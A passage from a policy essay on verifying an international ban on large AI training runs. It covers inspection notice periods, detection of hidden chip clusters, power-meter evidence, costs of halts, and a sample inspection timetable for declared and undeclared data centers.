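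A country with 50 large data centers could expect each one to be inspected every two and a half years on average. If inspectors chose sites and dates at random, a 60-day run would have about a 6% chance of coinciding with a visit. Challenge inspections follow a suspicion, so the chance should be higher, but the suspicion has to come from another source.

### Four suspicions

The next table shows which timetables would get inspectors inside while the evidence was still there. It groups hidden clusters by size, because size greatly affects the result.

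| Suspicion | Clocks short enough | Clocks too slow | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster of 100,000 chips | 24 hours | 120 hours and longer, against fast crews | Searches at the gates from the moment of notice |
| Hidden cluster of 5,000 chips | 2 hours, if it is on a declared campus | 24 hours and longer | Watchers in place before the notice, chip tracking |
| Undeclared run in progress | None | All | A power meter or chip snapshots from before the notice |
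| Finished run | None reliably | All | Deposited fingerprints, stored meter readings, witnesses |
| Forbidden model already copied out | None | All | Limits on outgoing data, checks where large models run |

#### A hidden cluster

Twenty-four hours is short enough for inspectors to catch a very large hidden cluster. They would find 789 racks with about 56,800 chips, which the operator could hardly explain away. With 120 hours, slower crews would leave 589 racks behind, while faster crews would leave none.

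For a hidden 5,000-chip cluster, only the IAEA's two-hour rule is short enough, and it applies only at a declared site that inspectors are already visiting. Anywhere else, someone has to watch the exits before the host learns the site's name. At declared sites, cameras can do this. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to monitor what enters and leaves if both sides could watch the footage, and that this monitoring could be ready in under two years.

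At an undeclared site, the accuser may have only its satellites to watch for equipment being moved. The draft agreement bars members from interfering with other members' satellites or deliberately concealing things from them. Seven trucks leaving a warehouse on the night of a notice would look suspicious, but the accuser would see them only if a satellite passed over at the right time.

The draft also protects people who report concealed chips, including contractors and suppliers. It voids contracts that would silence them and offers them and their families asylum. A violator who hired a crew to empty a building in one night would create new witnesses, because the crew would know that something was wrong.

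#### An undeclared run in progress

None of the timetables is short enough for inspectors to catch a run in progress, so they would need meter readings or chip snapshots from before the notice.

The wording of the ban also affects what inspectors must prove. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Inspectors would then only have to show that a large undeclared run took place, without judging how dangerous the model was.

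#### A finished run

If a training run ended months before a notice, the operator has already had time to erase the logs. Shorter notice then helps only with files the operator still needs, such as the finished model or the training data for its successor.

Most of the useful evidence therefore has to be recorded during the run. Keeping files for thirty days, as suggested earlier, would be too short. Storing one 16-terabyte checkpoint a day for a year would take 292 drives of 20 terabytes each, a small expense compared with 100,000 AI chips. Even if the operator never reported the run, it would still need to explain a month of meter readings that showed the rhythm of training in a hall that supposedly only answered users' questions.

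Baker and colleagues discuss what to do if a state won't cooperate. Other states could presume that it had broken the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. This matters most for finished runs, where inspectors may have a strong anomaly but no surviving model.

#### A model that has already left

Once the operator has copied a forbidden model to another country, inspectors who visit the data center where it was trained are probably in the wrong place. Scher and Thiergart note that joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk of people moving weights out improperly, though they don't develop the idea. The monitoring might show only that a very large file had left the data center.

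Inspectors could also look for the model where someone is using it. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with one trillion weights needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, more than the 16 H100s the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities. If the operator compresses the weights to half a byte each, seven chips are enough, so the model could run outside a monitored facility without exceeding the limit.

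Scher and colleagues concede that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They worried less about existing models because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then, so a drafter shouldn't rely on that judgment.

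### Does a quick halt make every notice period useless?

If an operator can stop a run within minutes, it can always do so before a travelling team arrives. Cutting the warning from five days to one doesn't help inspectors see a computation that stopped in the first minute, though this may not mean that every notice period is worthless.

This argument is correct about the running computation, but inspectors may also be looking for hardware. Under a ban on undeclared clusters, the difference between 24 and 120 hours can determine whether they find 789 racks or none. Records from before the notice may also survive if the operator can't access them or has deposited their fingerprints.

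The halt can be evidence if a meter records it. At the rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips has an ordinary interruption about every 27 minutes, so the chance of one within ten minutes of a notice is about 31%. A single stop that soon after a notice therefore doesn't prove that the notice prompted it, but the same pattern in five inspections in a row would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

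### What the halts would cost

A violator that keeps halting its run also loses time. Article X doesn't set the length of an inspection, so this estimate assumes 84 hours, as under the CWC. With 24 hours' notice, each visit stops the run for 108 hours, or 4.5 days, and 20 visits a year stop it for 90 days. If the visits are evenly spaced, a 60-day run takes about 80 days.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. Ninety days is about half of that lead, so a government in a close race would care about it.

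But 90 days is close to the largest loss these inspections could cause. It would require all 20 visits to go to the same site and the Council to approve every one. A violator with spare chips elsewhere could also send the full training state there in 21 minutes and continue training.

| Response to 20 inspections in a year | Training time lost | Financial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Violator halts and runs lawful work instead | 90 days | Small, since the lawful work can earn money |
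| Violator moves the run to spare chips each time | About 7 hours | The spare chips |
| Innocent operator keeps running | None | Extra storage and staff time |
| Innocent operator has to stop every chip | 90 days | $432 million |

The last row uses the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour, or $4.8 million a day for 100,000 chips. A single inspection would cost an operator of that size $21.6 million. Ordering everyone to stop in order to slow violators will do more financial damage to innocent operators, because they have to leave their chips idle, while a violator that halts voluntarily can rent its chips out in the meantime.

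Such an order would also let a government slow a foreign competitor with weak accusations. In Tucker's fictional case, the inspectors left with some unresolved questions but found no banned chemicals in their samples. The inspected state then demanded that the accuser cover its expenses and lost profits and pay punitive damages for the bad publicity. An AI agreement should settle in advance who pays such costs.

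### Continuous monitoring with inspections as a backup

A June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, would make continuous monitoring the main layer of an AI agreement. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus any measurements that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data looked odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites. This fits the problem well because the best evidence of a training run has to exist before anyone gives notice.

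Their historical evidence is weaker than their reasoning. It comes from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, which shows what states were willing to sign but not which methods catch violators.

The draft superintelligence agreement has a similar structure. Its Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, and challenge inspections cover suspected sites. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already watch some private businesses this closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

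Two resident inspectors at each of 50 data centers would take 100 people, a fifth of the number needed to keep two on duty at each site at all hours. Their pay might be high. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But even at $500,000 each, pay for 100 inspectors would total $50 million a year, about the cost of ten days of computing at one 100,000-chip site.

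Operators could benefit from accepting monitors, because under the draft's shutdown rule a 100,000-chip site without adequate monitoring would stand idle, at a cost of about $1.75 billion a year. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. He says he is not an expert, but his view is consistent with the draft's rule.

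#### Intrusion and espionage

A monitor that watches a site all year can learn far more than a team that visits for 84 hours. War on the Rocks points out that one cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work. A monitor could find out how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. Even summary reports could reveal the timing of a company's experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyze them years later with better AI.

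The article's remedy is to let the inspected side check what the monitors collect, keep and pass on, and to separate the answer about compliance from everything else the monitors learn. For example, a meter could report only "training" or "no training". According to War on the Rocks, it is still conjecture whether this can work against a state that is trying to spy.

Similar fears have held up agreements before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. War on the Rocks adds that disputes over biodefense and export controls also hurt those talks, so the companies' fears only partly explain why the talks failed.

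#### Alarms and untested devices

Automatic alarms would also conflict with a limit on inspections. The daily power test described earlier would produce about 18 false alarms a year across 50 sites. If all 50 were in one country and every alarm triggered a challenge inspection, false alarms would use up about 18 of the 20 inspections allowed. This is another reason to have resident inspectors, who could look into most alarms without a formal inspection.

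The devices are largely untested against a determined state. Jeremie Harris of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI said in a podcast interview, Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confidently verify a Chinese halt doesn't exist today.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This would avoid the wait, and the inspectors could spot signs of a finished training run or a copied model that nobody could find by inspecting racks. But each government would be letting a rival's officials closely observe its companies' most valuable work, and inspectors can't join a laboratory they don't know about.

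For a more modest start, Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if states gave them access. Ansari also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous coverage on its own.

AI companies have accepted much less so far. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed an accord under which each company should work with an independent outside auditor. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance.

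### A sample timetable

The next table illustrates how the stages could fit together at two sites with 100,000 chips each, one declared and one undeclared. No government has proposed this timetable. The declared site has a registered perimeter, a running power meter, chips that save snapshots, daily deposits of fingerprints, and two inspectors living next door. The undeclared site has none of these. For both sites, a larger team is based in the country, five hours' drive away, and the host learns the site's name only when that team sets out.

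| Time after notice | Declared site | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The government, the operator and any backup company receive the notice together. The preservation duty starts. | The same |
| 5 minutes | The operator stops all deletion, cuts off remote administration and blocks large outgoing transfers. | The same duties apply, but nobody is there to check. |
| 10 minutes | The operator saves a checkpoint of every suspected job and deposits its fingerprint. | The host starts filming every exit. |
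| 15 minutes | The resident inspectors enter the suspected hall and watch the racks. | Filming continues. |
| 2 hours | The residents finish sealing the suspected racks, which stay powered but idle. | The requested perimeter becomes final. |
| 5 hours | The larger team arrives and the briefing starts. | The team takes over the exits and searches vehicles. The briefing starts. |
| 8 hours | Entry deadline for the whole team | Entry deadline |
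| Rest of day 1 | Ten inspectors count the chips. Suspected racks go back to work at hour 24 unless inspectors have found a problem. | Ten inspectors count the chips and trace cables and power lines. |
| Day 2 | Inspectors compare files with the deposited fingerprints and read the snapshots on 47 randomly chosen chips. | Inspectors copy surviving logs and compare the payroll with the staff on site. |
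| Day 3 | Inspectors rerun 24 short segments of declared training. | Inspectors interview staff and check purchase records. |
| Day 4 | The inspection ends at hour 92. | The same |
| Day 7 | The team submits a preliminary report. | The same |
| Day 90 | The preservation duty ends unless the inspectorate renews it. | The same |

At the declared site, an operator can still stop a forbidden run before the resident inspectors arrive. If the meter and the snapshots don't work as well as hoped, the inspectors won't catch the run, even if everyone keeps to the timetable.

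The undeclared site has five hours before foreign inspectors reach its gates. The faster crews could remove 125 racks in that time, leaving 1,264 for the inspectors to find. A site with only 5,000 chips would be empty by then.

Idling only the suspected racks would cost an innocent operator much less than a complete stop. If those racks held 10,000 chips and stood idle for 24 hours, the lost computing would be worth about $480,000.

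The timetable also depends on secrecy before minute zero. If the Council had to approve the inspection, it would have to vote without knowing the site's name, because otherwise the inspected state could warn the operator during the debate. The operator of the declared site would have agreed to inspections in advance, but an undeclared site might belong to a private owner who refuses entry. In a country that requires a warrant, officials would then have eight hours to get one. With the 48-hour wait assumed earlier, the warrant would arrive 40 hours late.
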